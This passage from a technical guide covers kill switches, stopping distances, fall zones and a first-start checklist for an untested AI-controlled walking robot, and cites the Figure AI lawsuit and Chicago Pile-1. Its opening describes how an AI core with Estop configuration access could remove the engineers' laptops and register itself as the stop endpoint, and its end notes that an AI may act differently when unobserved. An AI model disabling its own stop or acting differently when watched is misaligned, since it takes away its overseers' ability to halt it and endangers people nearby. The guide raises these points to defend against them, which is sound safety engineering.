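The check-ins also don't confirm that the person at the laptop is conscious. Boston Dynamics' *Estop*, the reference for programmers, includes a ready-made component that checks in periodically on its own, even if the person has fainted. It also lists a command that returns an endpoint to the level that permits motor power. A program can send this command, so the command itself doesn't require a person to reset the stop. Another function replaces the existing configuration with one that expects a single endpoint. An AI core with permission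 to use these functions could remove the engineers' laptops from the configuration and register itself instead. Engineers should withhold that permission and confirm that each function fails when called from the core's account.

A hardware motor lockout, a physical switch on the robot that blocks motor power, removes most of these dependencies. It works even if the laptop has crashed, and no message can undo it. Boston Dynamics notes that Spot can have software and hardware stops active at the same time, and the motors can't power on until all of them are cleared. The lockout is most useful before somebody lifts the robot or changes its battery, and much less useful once the robot is walking, because the person would have to catch up with it and reach past its legs.

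Earlier versions of Spot could not power their motors without the service, but software version 3.3 made it optional. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer arrangement, in which a client program sets a list of actions for the robot to take after different periods without contact. In the company's example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, begins an automatic return after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. One available action is a kill switch in the full sense because it immediately turns off both the motors and the robot's computers.

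That example suits an inspection robot that has walked out of radio range and can probably find its way back. It would be a bad choice for a first start, because after 15 seconds without contact an untested robot would set off on its own. The robot can also operate without such a list, and clients may remove one at any time. Before a first start, the engineers should read back the settings on the robot, then disconnect the laptop's network and time how long the motors stay on.

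### How far the robot travels before it stops

The size of the clear zone around a walking robot depends on the total time from the first sign of trouble to standstill. For the 60 kg robot, if the holder needs 1.0 second to notice the trouble and press the switch, the radio takes 0.1 seconds, the contactors take 0.05 seconds and braking takes 0.35 seconds, the total is 1.5 seconds.

The robot moves at its full 1.5 m/s for the first 1.15 seconds, covering 1.5 × 1.15 = 1.725 metres. It then slows steadily to a stop over 0.35 seconds, averaging half its full speed, which adds ½ × 1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26 metres. The total is about 2.0 metres.

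| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.99 m |
| Contactor delay halved | 1.95 m |
| Radio delay halved | 1.91 m |
| Braking time halved | 1.86 m |
| Holder's reaction time halved | 1.24 m |
| Walking speed halved, with the same braking force | 0.93 m |
| Holder takes 3 seconds | 4.99 m |
| Safety controller triggers the stop after 0.05 seconds | 0.41 m |

The holder accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 metres, so a faster radio would hardly change the distance. A holder who glances at a laptop can more than double it. Of the changes that don't require new equipment, walking more slowly helps most because it shortens every part of the distance.

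One second is a reasonable reaction time to assume for a holder who is watching with a finger on the button. Car drivers typically take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect a signal and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. At 1.5 seconds, the walking robot would travel 2.7 metres. Drivers have to move a foot, which takes longer than pressing with a finger. But they see thousands of brake lights and usually know what one means, while nobody has seen the new robot's faults before.

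Engineers can measure the delay by testing the person who will hold the switch. While the robot hangs from the frame, a script moves one leg at a random moment, and the safety controller records when the movement starts and when the stop signal arrives. Engineers should plan with the slowest result rather than the average. Even if all twenty trials take less than 1.2 seconds, they can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of reactions would take longer, using the same 95% confidence argument as for the clean starts. A holder who knows a trial is coming will also react faster than one who has watched the robot stand still for an hour.

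Automatic triggers avoid the delays from the person's reaction and the radio link. If the safety controller detects an excessive tilt or a crossed boundary within 0.05 seconds, the robot stops in about 0.4 metres. However, a trigger only responds to conditions that an engineer anticipated. It would not stop a robot that walks towards a visitor at a permitted speed, upright and inside its boundary. The holder is there for such cases, so the clear zone should still be based on the holder's reaction time.

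Some movements, such as a full-speed kick, are over before the person holding the switch can react. The switch can prevent a second kick, but only distance, a torque limit or disconnected motors can protect against the first.

The 2.0 metres are also a minimum, measured from the part of the robot closest to the person. A robot that topples forwards reaches further by roughly its own height. Somebody who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.25 metres during the stop. Keeping people behind a barrier is easier than adding up these distances while the robot is moving.

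### The holder's job

The person holding the kill switch should have no other task. An engineer who also reads the logs will probably be looking at a screen when the robot does something unusual, because that is when the logs are most worth reading. Watching for rare events is tiring, and people tend to miss more of them after about half an hour. Short turns help, as long as the robot stands still during each handover and the new holder says aloud that they have the switch.

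A second person matters most when the robot has caught somebody. Fortune (2023), citing a report in The Information based on two unnamed witnesses, describes a 2021 incident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. An engineer began working on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third pinned him against a surface and pushed its claws into his body, drawing blood from his back and arm. He got free after another worker pressed an emergency stop button. A padlocked cutout on each robot should have prevented the accident, but once the engineer was pinned, he depended on a colleague close enough to press the button.

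The holder also needs the authority to press the switch without asking, even if the person running the test is more senior. A question and an answer can easily take three seconds, and in that time a machine moving at walking speed travels another 4.5 metres. Anybody else in the room should have the same authority.

The more common problem is that the holder is reluctant to press the switch. A stop can do visible harm, such as damaging a robot or ruining a test in front of visitors, but nobody sees the accident it prevented. Suppose a needless stop costs $2,000 in repairs and lost time, and an injury would cost $500,000. Pressing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an injury is above 2,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.4%. At that threshold, about 249 out of 250 presses would be unnecessary. If a manager asks the holder to justify each one, the holder will learn to wait until the danger is obvious.

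Teams can counter this by agreeing in advance that a false stop won't count against the person who pressed the button, and by using instructions such as "if in doubt, press". They should also make stops less disruptive. A stop on the support frame delays work by only a few minutes, so it is a good place to practise until pressing the button feels ordinary. In one drill, the robot can make an unannounced but harmless movement. In another, the holder pretends to faint, and the engineers time how long it takes someone else to reach a button. In a third, someone removes the transmitter's battery, which should stop the robot without anyone pressing a button.

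People usually bypass a kill switch because something about it is inconvenient. Someone tapes an enabling device in its middle position because their hand hurts, or lengthens a time-out because the network drops out twice a day. Telling people not to do this is less effective than giving them a lighter switch or a better antenna. Two people can catch many of the remaining cases by checking a written list of every setting and bypass before each session.

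Restarting should be harder than stopping. Anyone may press the kill switch, but only one named person may reset it, after the team has found the cause and heard from whoever pressed it. That person should be able to see the whole clear zone during the reset. If the pressure to finish falls mainly on the test leader, somebody else should have the authority to reset. Guillotine's voting rules have the same asymmetry, but for a robot in a room, one person must be able to trigger the stop alone.

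### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A dispute at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, concerns who has the authority to insist on such measures. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. The company denies his account.

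According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reports or risk assessments for the robots. He says that in July 2025 he ran impact tests in which the company's second model, Figure 02, produced twenty times the force at which people feel pain. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door.

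Gruendel then pressed for an emergency stop for the robots that employees worked beside. According to Gizmodo's summary of the complaint, the company first seemed to cooperate but later more or less abandoned the effort. In *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a personal blog post, Kalil (2025) lists an emergency-stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded. According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the law firm DDG, Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and the company had allegedly discontinued its safety certification efforts.

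These accounts do not make clear whether the robots had no emergency stop or had one without a certificate. A button without a certificate may work every time, but no independent party has checked how often it would fail or whether a single fault could disable it. Kalil also reports an allegation that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls. If that is true, a certificate alone would not have protected them, because they also needed to be far enough away for the person holding the switch to react in time.

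Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. He says the company gave a change in business direction as the reason, and points to a raise and a favourable review a few weeks earlier. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the company said it dismissed him for poor performance and would refute the allegations in court. A spokesperson told CNBC that the claims were "falsehoods". Kalil complicates Gruendel's account by reporting that Gruendel had praised the company's "safety-forward approach" to product development in a public post on 30 June 2025, although the post was mainly about the robot's battery.

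The case rests on California laws that protect employees who report hazards or suspected violations. Under one of them, a court presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of such a complaint, but the employer can rebut the presumption. A court could therefore decide whether Figure punished Gruendel for his warnings without deciding whether its emergency stop was adequate. Gruendel is asking for lost pay, damages and a jury trial. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote, and the coverage from November and December 2025 reports no ruling on the allegations.

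## Stopping a machine that falls when power is cut

Most factory machines stop when they lose power, but a walking robot falls over. An engineer who cuts the power to protect somebody may drop a 60 kg robot on that person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Standards for ordinary machines assume that cutting the power makes a machine safe, but a two-legged robot is safe only while something keeps it balanced.

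Brakes that lock the joints would stop the bent knees from folding, but the rigid robot could still tip over on its small feet. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and 0.1 m behind the front edge of its feet, it tips over once it leans forward by more than about 6°. In the middle of a step, its centre of mass may not be above the standing foot, and the robot then topples unless it can put the other foot down.

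### Fall energy and the fall zone

When the robot falls from standing to lying, its centre of mass drops about 0.8 m. The fall releases

E = mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules,

about seven times the robot's kinetic energy at walking speed. In free fall, 0.8 m takes only 0.4 seconds, and the speed at the end is about 4 m/s. The joints and the floor absorb some of the energy, but if a person's body has to stop just 100 joules over 2 cm, the average force is 5,000 newtons.

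In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that the average humanoid robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They warn that a robot that fails could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

To find the fall zone, suppose the robot is 1.6 m tall, with shoulders at 1.3 m and arms 0.6 m long. If it tips over without bending, it pivots at its feet, and every part lands as far from the feet as it was above them. The head lands 1.6 m away, and raised hands land 1.3 + 0.6 = 1.9 m away. Since the robot could fall in any direction, the fall zone is a circle of radius 1.9 m around its feet.

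This circle moves with a walking robot. Given the reaction and switching times used for the stopping distance, the robot walks about 1.7 m before its motors lose power, and may then slide another 0.2 m. Anybody in front of it should therefore be at least 1.7 + 0.2 + 1.9 = 3.8 m away. Scientific American reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised people in 2025 to stay 3 m from a full-size walking robot. That distance is enough when the robot is standing still, but not for somebody directly in its path while it walks.

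### What each stop does

| Stop | When the motors stop driving | What the robot does | What must still work | Risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate power cut | About 0.05 s after the signal | Collapses or topples | Contactors or safe torque off | High inside the fall zone |
| Damping mode | About as fast, if the drives respond | Sinks over a second or two, but may topple | Drives, and usually their power supply | Lower if it sinks upright |
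| Controlled sit or kneel, then a cut | After one to several seconds | Lowers itself, then settles | Computer, sensors, motors and battery | Low if it works; otherwise a fall that comes later |
| Immediate cut on a support frame | About 0.05 s after the signal | Hangs from the frame | Contactors or safe torque off, and the frame | Low, apart from swinging limbs |

In damping mode, each drive opposes movement with a torque proportional to the joint's speed. It applies no torque to a joint at rest, so the robot sinks. Suppose the drive applies 60 N·m for every radian per second. A slightly bent knee that carries a load of 29 N·m turns at about 0.5 radians per second. At a right angle, the load is about 83 N·m and the knee turns at 1.4 radians per second, which lowers the hips at 0.4 m/s. In free fall from the same starting posture, the hips would be moving at about 2 m/s when the knee reached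 a right angle.

Damping can work without a computer. If a relay connects a motor's windings to each other, the turning motor generates a current that brakes it. With the 0.3 V per radian per second and 9:1 gearbox from the earlier example, and 0.36 Ω in the circuit, the braking torque at the knee is (9 × 0.3)² ÷ 0.36 ≈ 20 N·m per radian per second. The robot sinks about three times as fast, but the braking still works with a dead battery. Neither method helps much once the robot has tipped over the edge of its feet, because it can then fall without bending a joint.

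Stops with the same name can behave differently depending on the maker. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, for the four-legged RBQ, describes an emergency button that puts every joint into high damping. The legs resist movement but accept no commands, and the robot may settle to the ground. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes. The University of Melbourne's *operation basics* for a robot dog warns that the damping command drops the robot to the ground, sometimes loudly.

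A robot falls harder when a stop cuts power without damping. Unitree Robotics' *B1 User Manual* (2022) warns that this four-legged robot drops flat if forced to shut down while standing. The immediate stop on AgiBot's X2, a humanoid, goes straight to zero torque. For a normal shutdown, AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* recommends damping first, with the robot sitting on a stool 35–40 cm high or held by one or two people while they lay it down. Anyone holding the robot is inside the fall zone if somebody triggers the immediate stop.

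Engineers should also measure how long the stop command takes. *G1 developer remote control* describes a two-button damping command that serves as the emergency stop on Unitree's G1 humanoid and works even in debug mode. The *R1 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP gives the same two buttons for the smaller R1 but specifies holding them for more than five seconds, which is far too long if the robot is walking towards somebody. The R1 also can't balance while it is standing up, so an operator has to hold it by a handle at the shoulder.

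Power can be cut immediately and safely if a support frame is strong enough to catch the robot. Suppose a 60 kg robot hangs from a rope that has 0.1 m of slack and stretches by 0.05 m as it catches the robot. The fall releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.15 ≈ 88 joules. If the rope stretches like a spring, the peak force is 2 × 88 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 3,500 newtons, six times the robot's weight, so a hoist that can barely lift the robot might not catch it.

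### When the descent needs the part that failed

A robot can lower itself gently only if its sensors, motors, battery and controlling program all work, and it may need to be stopped because one of these has failed. Cutting the power immediately works even when almost everything else has failed, but it makes the robot fall.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that an earlier version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and communication problems could make Digit fall. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop that also works if communication is lost. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

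The usual answer combines a timed descent with a hard cut. On the walking robot, it could work like this:

1. The safety controller receives the stop signal, blocks the AI core's commands and starts a 1.5-second timer.
2. The drives follow a stored movement that bends the knees and lowers the robot's centre of mass by 0.5 m in one second.
3. If the robot tilts by more than 15° or a joint falls behind the stored movement, the safety controller switches to damping.
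4. When the timer runs out, a separate circuit activates safe torque off, even if the robot is still upright.

If the descent succeeds, the robot's centre of mass has only 0.3 m left to fall, which releases about 177 joules instead of 470. If the drives do not carry out the stored movement and the robot keeps walking for another 1.5 seconds before it falls, the clear distance needed in front of it grows from 3.8 m to about 6.1 m.

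This answer assumes that the fault is in the AI core, that everything the descent needs still works, that the floor is flat and clear, and that the robot is in a posture from which the stored movement works. A robot caught in mid-step has to put its foot down first. Ding and colleagues add that braking too hard can cause a fall.

A fixed movement is easy to check, but it can't respond to a push or an awkward starting posture. A program that can respond has to balance the robot, which makes it much harder to verify than the short safety program engineers want. Ding and colleagues tested the second approach on a G1 in a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell. Their stop command directed the robot's own balancing program to stand still. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and each time the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. Twelve successes are encouraging, but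 at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

The reliability of the balancing program is also unknown, and the program runs on a computer without a safety rating. It takes the place of the two contactors that cut the power in a conventional emergency stop. In the Siemens design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, those contactors have a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A robot that stays standing depends on the program the whole time, so descending to the floor is the better choice for an untested machine.

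### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some researchers want the robot to check whether it can still stop upright before it tries. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one program to stop a G1 on its feet and two others to estimate whether the stop would succeed. The robot goes into damping mode unless both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings, a tenth of a second in all.

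In simulation, the program stopped the robot without a fall in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts from postures and movements it hadn't trained on. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, but dropped between 2 and 3 m/s. In a separate simulated test, screening stops with the estimates wrongly allowed 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall and blocked about a tenth of those that would have worked. On the real robot, the three easiest movements each led to between one and three failures in 30 attempts, and the hardest led to 28. These real-world figures are weaker evidence because Long and colleagues hadn't recorded the robot's posture and had to infer the failures from the estimates themselves.

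A robot can also hit something when it is stopped. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 pick up objects from a conveyor, and counted a stop as unsafe if the robot fell or hit something. In most of the unsafe stops in their simulations, the feet were still and the upper body struck something as the arms returned to their default position. Stopping was therefore riskier during picking and placing than during steady walking. A stored descent should keep the arms away from nearby equipment, and engineers should test it from working postures too.

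Sun and colleagues claim that a monitor that recognises more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk-reduction requirements of safety integrity level 2. In simulation, their monitor's strictest setting recognised 99.4%, but rejected 38% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. On the real robot, the monitor recognised 94%. The claim is too strong, because accuracy on test cases doesn't show how often the computer or a sensor will fail. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote later that year that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

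### ISO 25785-1 and the dispute over emergency stops

The planned standard for these machines is ISO 25785-1. ISO lists it as a committee draft, one stage past the working draft that Sharif described. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots are included. The standard excludes robots used outside industrial workplaces and those whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so a first walk steered entirely by remote control might fall outside its scope.

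Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation association A3, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the text, and that Franklin named falls after a loss of power as a new hazard to consider. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The standard will therefore probably require evidence that a stop doesn't create an unacceptable danger, without prescribing whether the robot stands, kneels or falls. ISO-wide voting is still to come, and the requirements could change.

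DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Europe. China is preparing its own system of standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan that covers safety and sets a target date of 2028. Prather and Keller had warned that separate standards bodies could produce conflicting requirements.

Experts agree that cutting a robot's power can make matters worse, but they disagree about what should replace it. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a 2025 trade fair that the industry lacked even a basic red stop button for robots (Tech Briefs, 2025). Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics wants robots to slow down, change course or pause before a full stop becomes necessary. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, he argues that current safety systems respond too readily as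 if the worst will happen. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* focuses on unavoidable falls and describes a safety controller that uses damping to guide the robot down.

All three companies have products to sell, and their proposals apply at different stages. Slowing down early reduces the number of emergency stops, but it relies on a program to assess the situation correctly. The person holding the switch still needs a way to stop the robot when that program is wrong, and a guided fall is useful only if the space around the robot is clear.

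For the first tests, engineers can avoid much of this dispute by keeping the robot on its frame until the descent has worked repeatedly. The distances below are based on the 1.5-second timer and include a small margin.

| Phase | Stop to use | Where people should be |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging, feet off the floor | Immediate cut | Beyond the reach of the limbs |
| Standing or stepping, with the rope ready to catch the robot | Immediate cut; practise the timed descent separately | Beyond the reach of the limbs and the swing of the rope |
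| Walking freely at 0.5 m/s | Timed descent, then a hard cut | Behind a barrier, at least 3.5 m from the robot |
| Walking freely at 1.5 m/s | Timed descent, then a hard cut | Behind a barrier, at least 6.5 m from the robot |
| Descent untested, or the safety controller reports a fault | Immediate cut, on the frame only | Beyond the reach of the limbs |
| End of the session | Sit on a firm support, then damping, then a cut | Outside the fall zone until the robot is seated |

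## The first start, step by step

Engineers start an untested robot one part at a time, following a written checklist. Each step has an expected reading, an abort condition and a hold point. The expected reading, which the engineers write down before the step begins, is the value they should see if everything works. The abort condition is a reading at which they must stop. At the hold point, nobody may continue until a named person has confirmed a stated result.

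### From the cutouts to the first walk

The walking robot's checklist has eight steps. A test leader runs it with an electrical engineer, a software engineer and the person who holds the switch.

| Step | Expected reading | Abort if | Hold point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test every cutout with the core off | Motor supply falls below 5 V within 3 seconds; each channel alone releases both contactors | A contactor stays closed, or the supply is above 5 V after 10 seconds | Electrical engineer writes down every voltage |
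| 2. Power the safety controller alone | Enable line at 0 V until someone resets it; tilt within 1° of a spirit level | The line comes on by itself, or stays on beyond a 15° tilt | Software engineer compares the program version and limits with the written list |
| 3. Power the core with no outputs | At most 150 W; heat sink steady near 60 °C after 30 minutes; only known devices | Heat sink reaches 80 °C, or an unknown device appears | Electrical engineer confirms the device list |
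| 4. Replay recorded sensor data | Commands within 0.5 N·m of those from the development computer | A difference of 2 N·m, or a gap of 20 milliseconds between commands | Software engineer signs the comparison |
| 5. Connect one motor at low torque | Knee bends 30° in the right direction at 3–5 N·m | Knee moves 2° the wrong way, or needs more than 8 N·m | Electrical engineer confirms direction and torque |
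| 6. Run the whole machine suspended | Joints hold a posture within 2° for ten minutes; every stop device halts moving legs | A joint exceeds 0.5 radians per second, or a stop device fails | Switch holder confirms each device |
| 7. Put the feet on the ground | Rope load falls from 589 newtons to zero in four stages; tilt below 3° | Tilt reaches 6°, or a knee reaches its torque cap | Test leader approves each stage |
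| 8. Let it move freely in an empty zone | 3 m in about 6 seconds; tilt below 5° | Tilt reaches 10°, the robot strays 0.3 m from its line, or anybody crosses the barrier | Test leader and switch holder both say "clear" aloud |

This order limits the possible causes of a fault. If the robot kicked on a first start with everything connected, the engineers would have to check twelve drives, their sensors, the wiring, the program and the model. If the knee moves the wrong way in step 5, they have only one motor and one sensor to check, and step 4 has already shown that the core computes the right commands.

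In step 1, the engineers unplug the core and put a voltmeter on its power connector to check that the kill switch cuts the computer branch as well as the motor branch.

Step 3 is much easier if the computer and the motors have separate supplies. ROBOTIS's *Quick Start* for the THORMANG3 humanoid has the user plug one cable into an 18 V supply for the computers and another into a 24 V supply for the body. An engineer could leave the body cable unplugged and run only the computers, although ROBOTIS's instructions are to connect both.

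The recording replayed in step 4 can't respond to commands. As on the bench, a core that measures no response from the knee pushes harder, and after about a second its commands mean little. The engineers therefore play the same recording to the same model on the development computer and compare the two sets of commands. A difference can reveal an outdated model file, two sensor channels in the wrong order, or a program that sends degrees where the model expects radians. They should also play damaged recordings, for example with one sensor frozen, to see whether the commands stay within limits.

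In step 5, the engineers can calculate the torque in advance. They clamp the thigh to the frame, so that only the lower leg moves. If it weighs 3 kg and its centre of mass is 0.2 m from the knee, holding it at 30° takes

3 × 9.81 × 0.2 × sin 30° ≈ 2.9 N·m,

and friction might add another 2 N·m. A reading of 9 N·m could mean that the knee has trapped a cable. A reading of 0.5 N·m is just as suspicious, because the motor can't hold the leg up with so little, so the current sensor is probably wrong.

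A load cell in the rope lets the engineers transfer the weight gradually in step 7. As they lower the robot, the rope load falls from 589 newtons to 441, 294, 147 and finally zero. At half weight, each bent knee needs about 14.7 N·m, just under the 15 N·m cap in force since step 5. The next stage needs 22 N·m, so the engineers have to raise the cap, and this should be a separate hold point. They might set it to 40 N·m for standing. Walking puts the whole weight briefly on one leg, whose knee then needs about 59 N·m, so they would raise the cap again to 80 N·m before step 8. By then people's safety depends on the barrier. The cap should apply only to torque the core commands. Damping needs about 83 N·m when the knees are bent at a right angle, and capping it would make the robot sink too fast.

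At the end of the session, the robot should be standing still before anyone hoists it. Fourier, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, warns that lifting its robot in walking mode may leave the legs uncontrolled.

After an abort, the team goes back to the earliest step that the repair could have affected. They return to step 1 after replacing a contactor, to step 3 after changing the model, and to step 5 after correcting a sensor lead.

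### What makers' start procedures contain

Robot makers publish shorter procedures. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for the X2 humanoid recommends a suspended start for people who write their own programs for the robot. The user hangs the robot with its feet off the floor, checks that the battery is more than half full, switches the robot on and leaves it alone for about a minute. Initialisation is complete when all joints are at zero torque. The user then lowers the robot until both feet are flat on the floor and has the motors hold a fixed standing posture. Once the rope is slack, the user switches the robot to a self-balancing mode and releases the hook when the robot is standing stably.

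Unitree's G1 humanoid starts in a similar way. In MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual*, the robot also hangs for about a minute until its joints reach zero torque. The user presses one pair of buttons for damping and another for a ready posture, lowers the robot to the floor and starts the control program. Unitree's *G1 User Manual* warns that the robot then begins to step in place, which could startle someone who expects it to stand still. The user releases the hook once the movement is steady.

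Fourier's *Operation Guidance* tells the user to connect the suspended robot's battery before releasing the emergency stop and pressing the power button, so the stop stays engaged while the user handles the battery. The user starts the control program from an app and follows the app's prompts to lower the robot.

| Robot | Before the feet touch the floor | Condition for releasing the hook | Test of the emergency stop |
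|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 | About a minute's wait until all joints reach zero torque | Robot stands stably | None |
| Unitree G1 | About a minute's wait, then damping and a ready posture | Movement has steadied | User presses the stop buttons, but while the joints are at rest |
| Fourier GR-3 | Wait for a steady green light, then start the program by app | App prompts | None |

These procedures cover roughly steps 6 to 8 of the checklist. That is reasonable for a customer running the maker's own software, since the maker should have done the earlier steps at the factory. It is less reasonable for the programmers to whom AgiBot recommends the suspended start, because their programs are new. The only expected readings in the three procedures are battery levels and indicator lights. They set no numerical abort limits and name nobody who has to confirm a result.

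The lack of an emergency stop test is the most serious gap. AgiBot's user manual says to use the emergency stop only in an emergency, because it makes the robot collapse. On the frame, the robot would only hang from the rope, so that is the right place to test the button. Unitree's procedure comes close to a test, because the damping buttons also serve as the emergency stop. Pressing them shows that the remote control works, but not that it can stop a moving leg. To test that, a user could press them again while the suspended robot is moving into its ready posture.

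Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* requires users to keep the emergency stop within reach during all first tests, and to check that it halts motion before they drive the robot remotely or let it navigate. The University of Illinois requires people in one of its robotics laboratories to keep a hand on the emergency stop button whenever they run new code.

Published clearances can also be too small. The X2 is 1.31 m tall, so its fall zone reaches at least 1.3 m from its feet. AgiBot's manual gives a minimum distance of 0.5 m in one place and 1 m in another, both inside the fall zone.

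Fourier's GR-3 is a hazard even while it hangs, because its arms move as it powers on, just as the user lets go of a button on its body. The user is within reach of the arms and may not have a free hand for a stop device. Fourier's *Preparation Before Operation* lists a wired and a wireless emergency stop among the items in the box, but its steps don't include testing either one.

Four-legged robots can also move without warning. NExT Lab's *Robot Dog Setup*, from a University of Melbourne workshop, tells users of Unitree's Go2 to be ready to use the emergency stop every time they switch the robot on, because its limbs may flail if it fails to start properly. It also warns them not to hold the robot down.

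A software update can change the procedure. Unitree's first G1 manual gives L1 and A as the buttons for damping, while MYBOTSHOP's gives L2 and B for the current software. Someone who learned the old combination might press it in an emergency and get no response. MYBOTSHOP tells users to confirm which software version their robot has before following any button instructions. Its manual also recommends connecting the robot's computer to the internet over Wi-Fi and prints its default password, "123". A team that follows the quick-start chapter would undo its network isolation before any motor turned.

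### The first start of Chicago Pile-1

In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues faced a similar problem when they built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, by stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reproduction factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. During construction, the group kept k below 1 with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons.

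The group knew roughly when the pile would be able to run. Every night they left indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. The result should fall to zero at the layer where k reaches 1. It was 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, a fall of about 5.2 per layer. A straight line through these points reaches zero 9.5 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 1.8 layers later, at about layer 56. The same calculation gives layer 53 from the readings at layers 45 and 47, and layer 55 from those at layers 47 and 51. These earlier estimates erred on the safe side by being too low, and they improved as the pile grew. The group stopped building at layer 57.

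These measurements mattered because the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. If the builders had relied on those estimates, they could have passed the critical size without noticing, with only the cadmium strips holding back the reaction.

Allardice and Trapnell (1946), in *The First Pile*, reconstructed the start from interviews with the people present. On the evening of 1 December, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the two crews building the pile, were certain that it would run if they removed the rods. Their agreement not to start it without Fermi and the rest of the group was in effect a hold point, so they locked the rods and waited until morning.

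The next day, the group had several ways to stop the reaction, and each manual one had a named person:

- George Weil moved the last control rod by hand.
- An automatic rod would enter the pile if the neutron count passed a set level.
- Zinn controlled a weighted emergency rod called "Zip", tied to the balcony by a rope.
- Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut that rope with an axe.
- Harold Lichtenberger, Warren Nyer and Alvin Graves stood above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

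The automatic rod depended on instruments, Zip needed only its weight and somebody to release it, and the cadmium solution would work even if every rod jammed. Fermi reports that any one of the cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. Everybody rehearsed, though Hilberry did not take his part very seriously and later said he "felt silly as hell," according to Argonne National Laboratory.

At 10:37, Fermi told Weil to pull out the rod until 13 feet remained in the pile. He pointed to the place on the chart where the neutron count would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the rod out by another foot, then six inches, then further, and Fermi correctly predicted the reading each time. Just after 11:35, the automatic rod dropped into the pile with a loud crash that startled everyone, because somebody had set its trip level too low. Fermi sent the group to lunch, and they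 reset the rod before continuing in the afternoon.

At 3:25, Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and predicted that this time the neutron count would keep rising. It did, and the reactor ran at about half a watt until 3:53. Despite a chart recorder and dozens of witnesses, the sources disagree about the details. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) includes a correction from Anderson, who put the start of the reaction at 3:36. Allardice and Trapnell describe Fermi ordering Zinn to insert Zip at the end, whereas Fermi's report attributes the shutdown to the automatic safety device. Engineers starting a robot should record which device ended each run, because a manual stop doesn't show that the automatic one works.

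The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Fermi could use a single number, k, and a theory to predict how the pile would respond to each movement of the rod, but there is no such number for an AI model. Engineers can predict the torque in a robot's knee, but not what the model will do when it sees something unfamiliar through its camera, and small increases in what it is allowed to do can cause large changes in its behaviour.

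Fermi also had time to react. With all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about once a minute, so ten seconds of hesitation would have raised it by only 12%. Going from half a watt to 200 watts, the level the group reached ten days later, would have taken almost nine minutes. By contrast, a robot's knee can injure someone in a tenth of a second. The pile behaved the same way whether or not anybody was watching, which engineers can't assume of an AI system.

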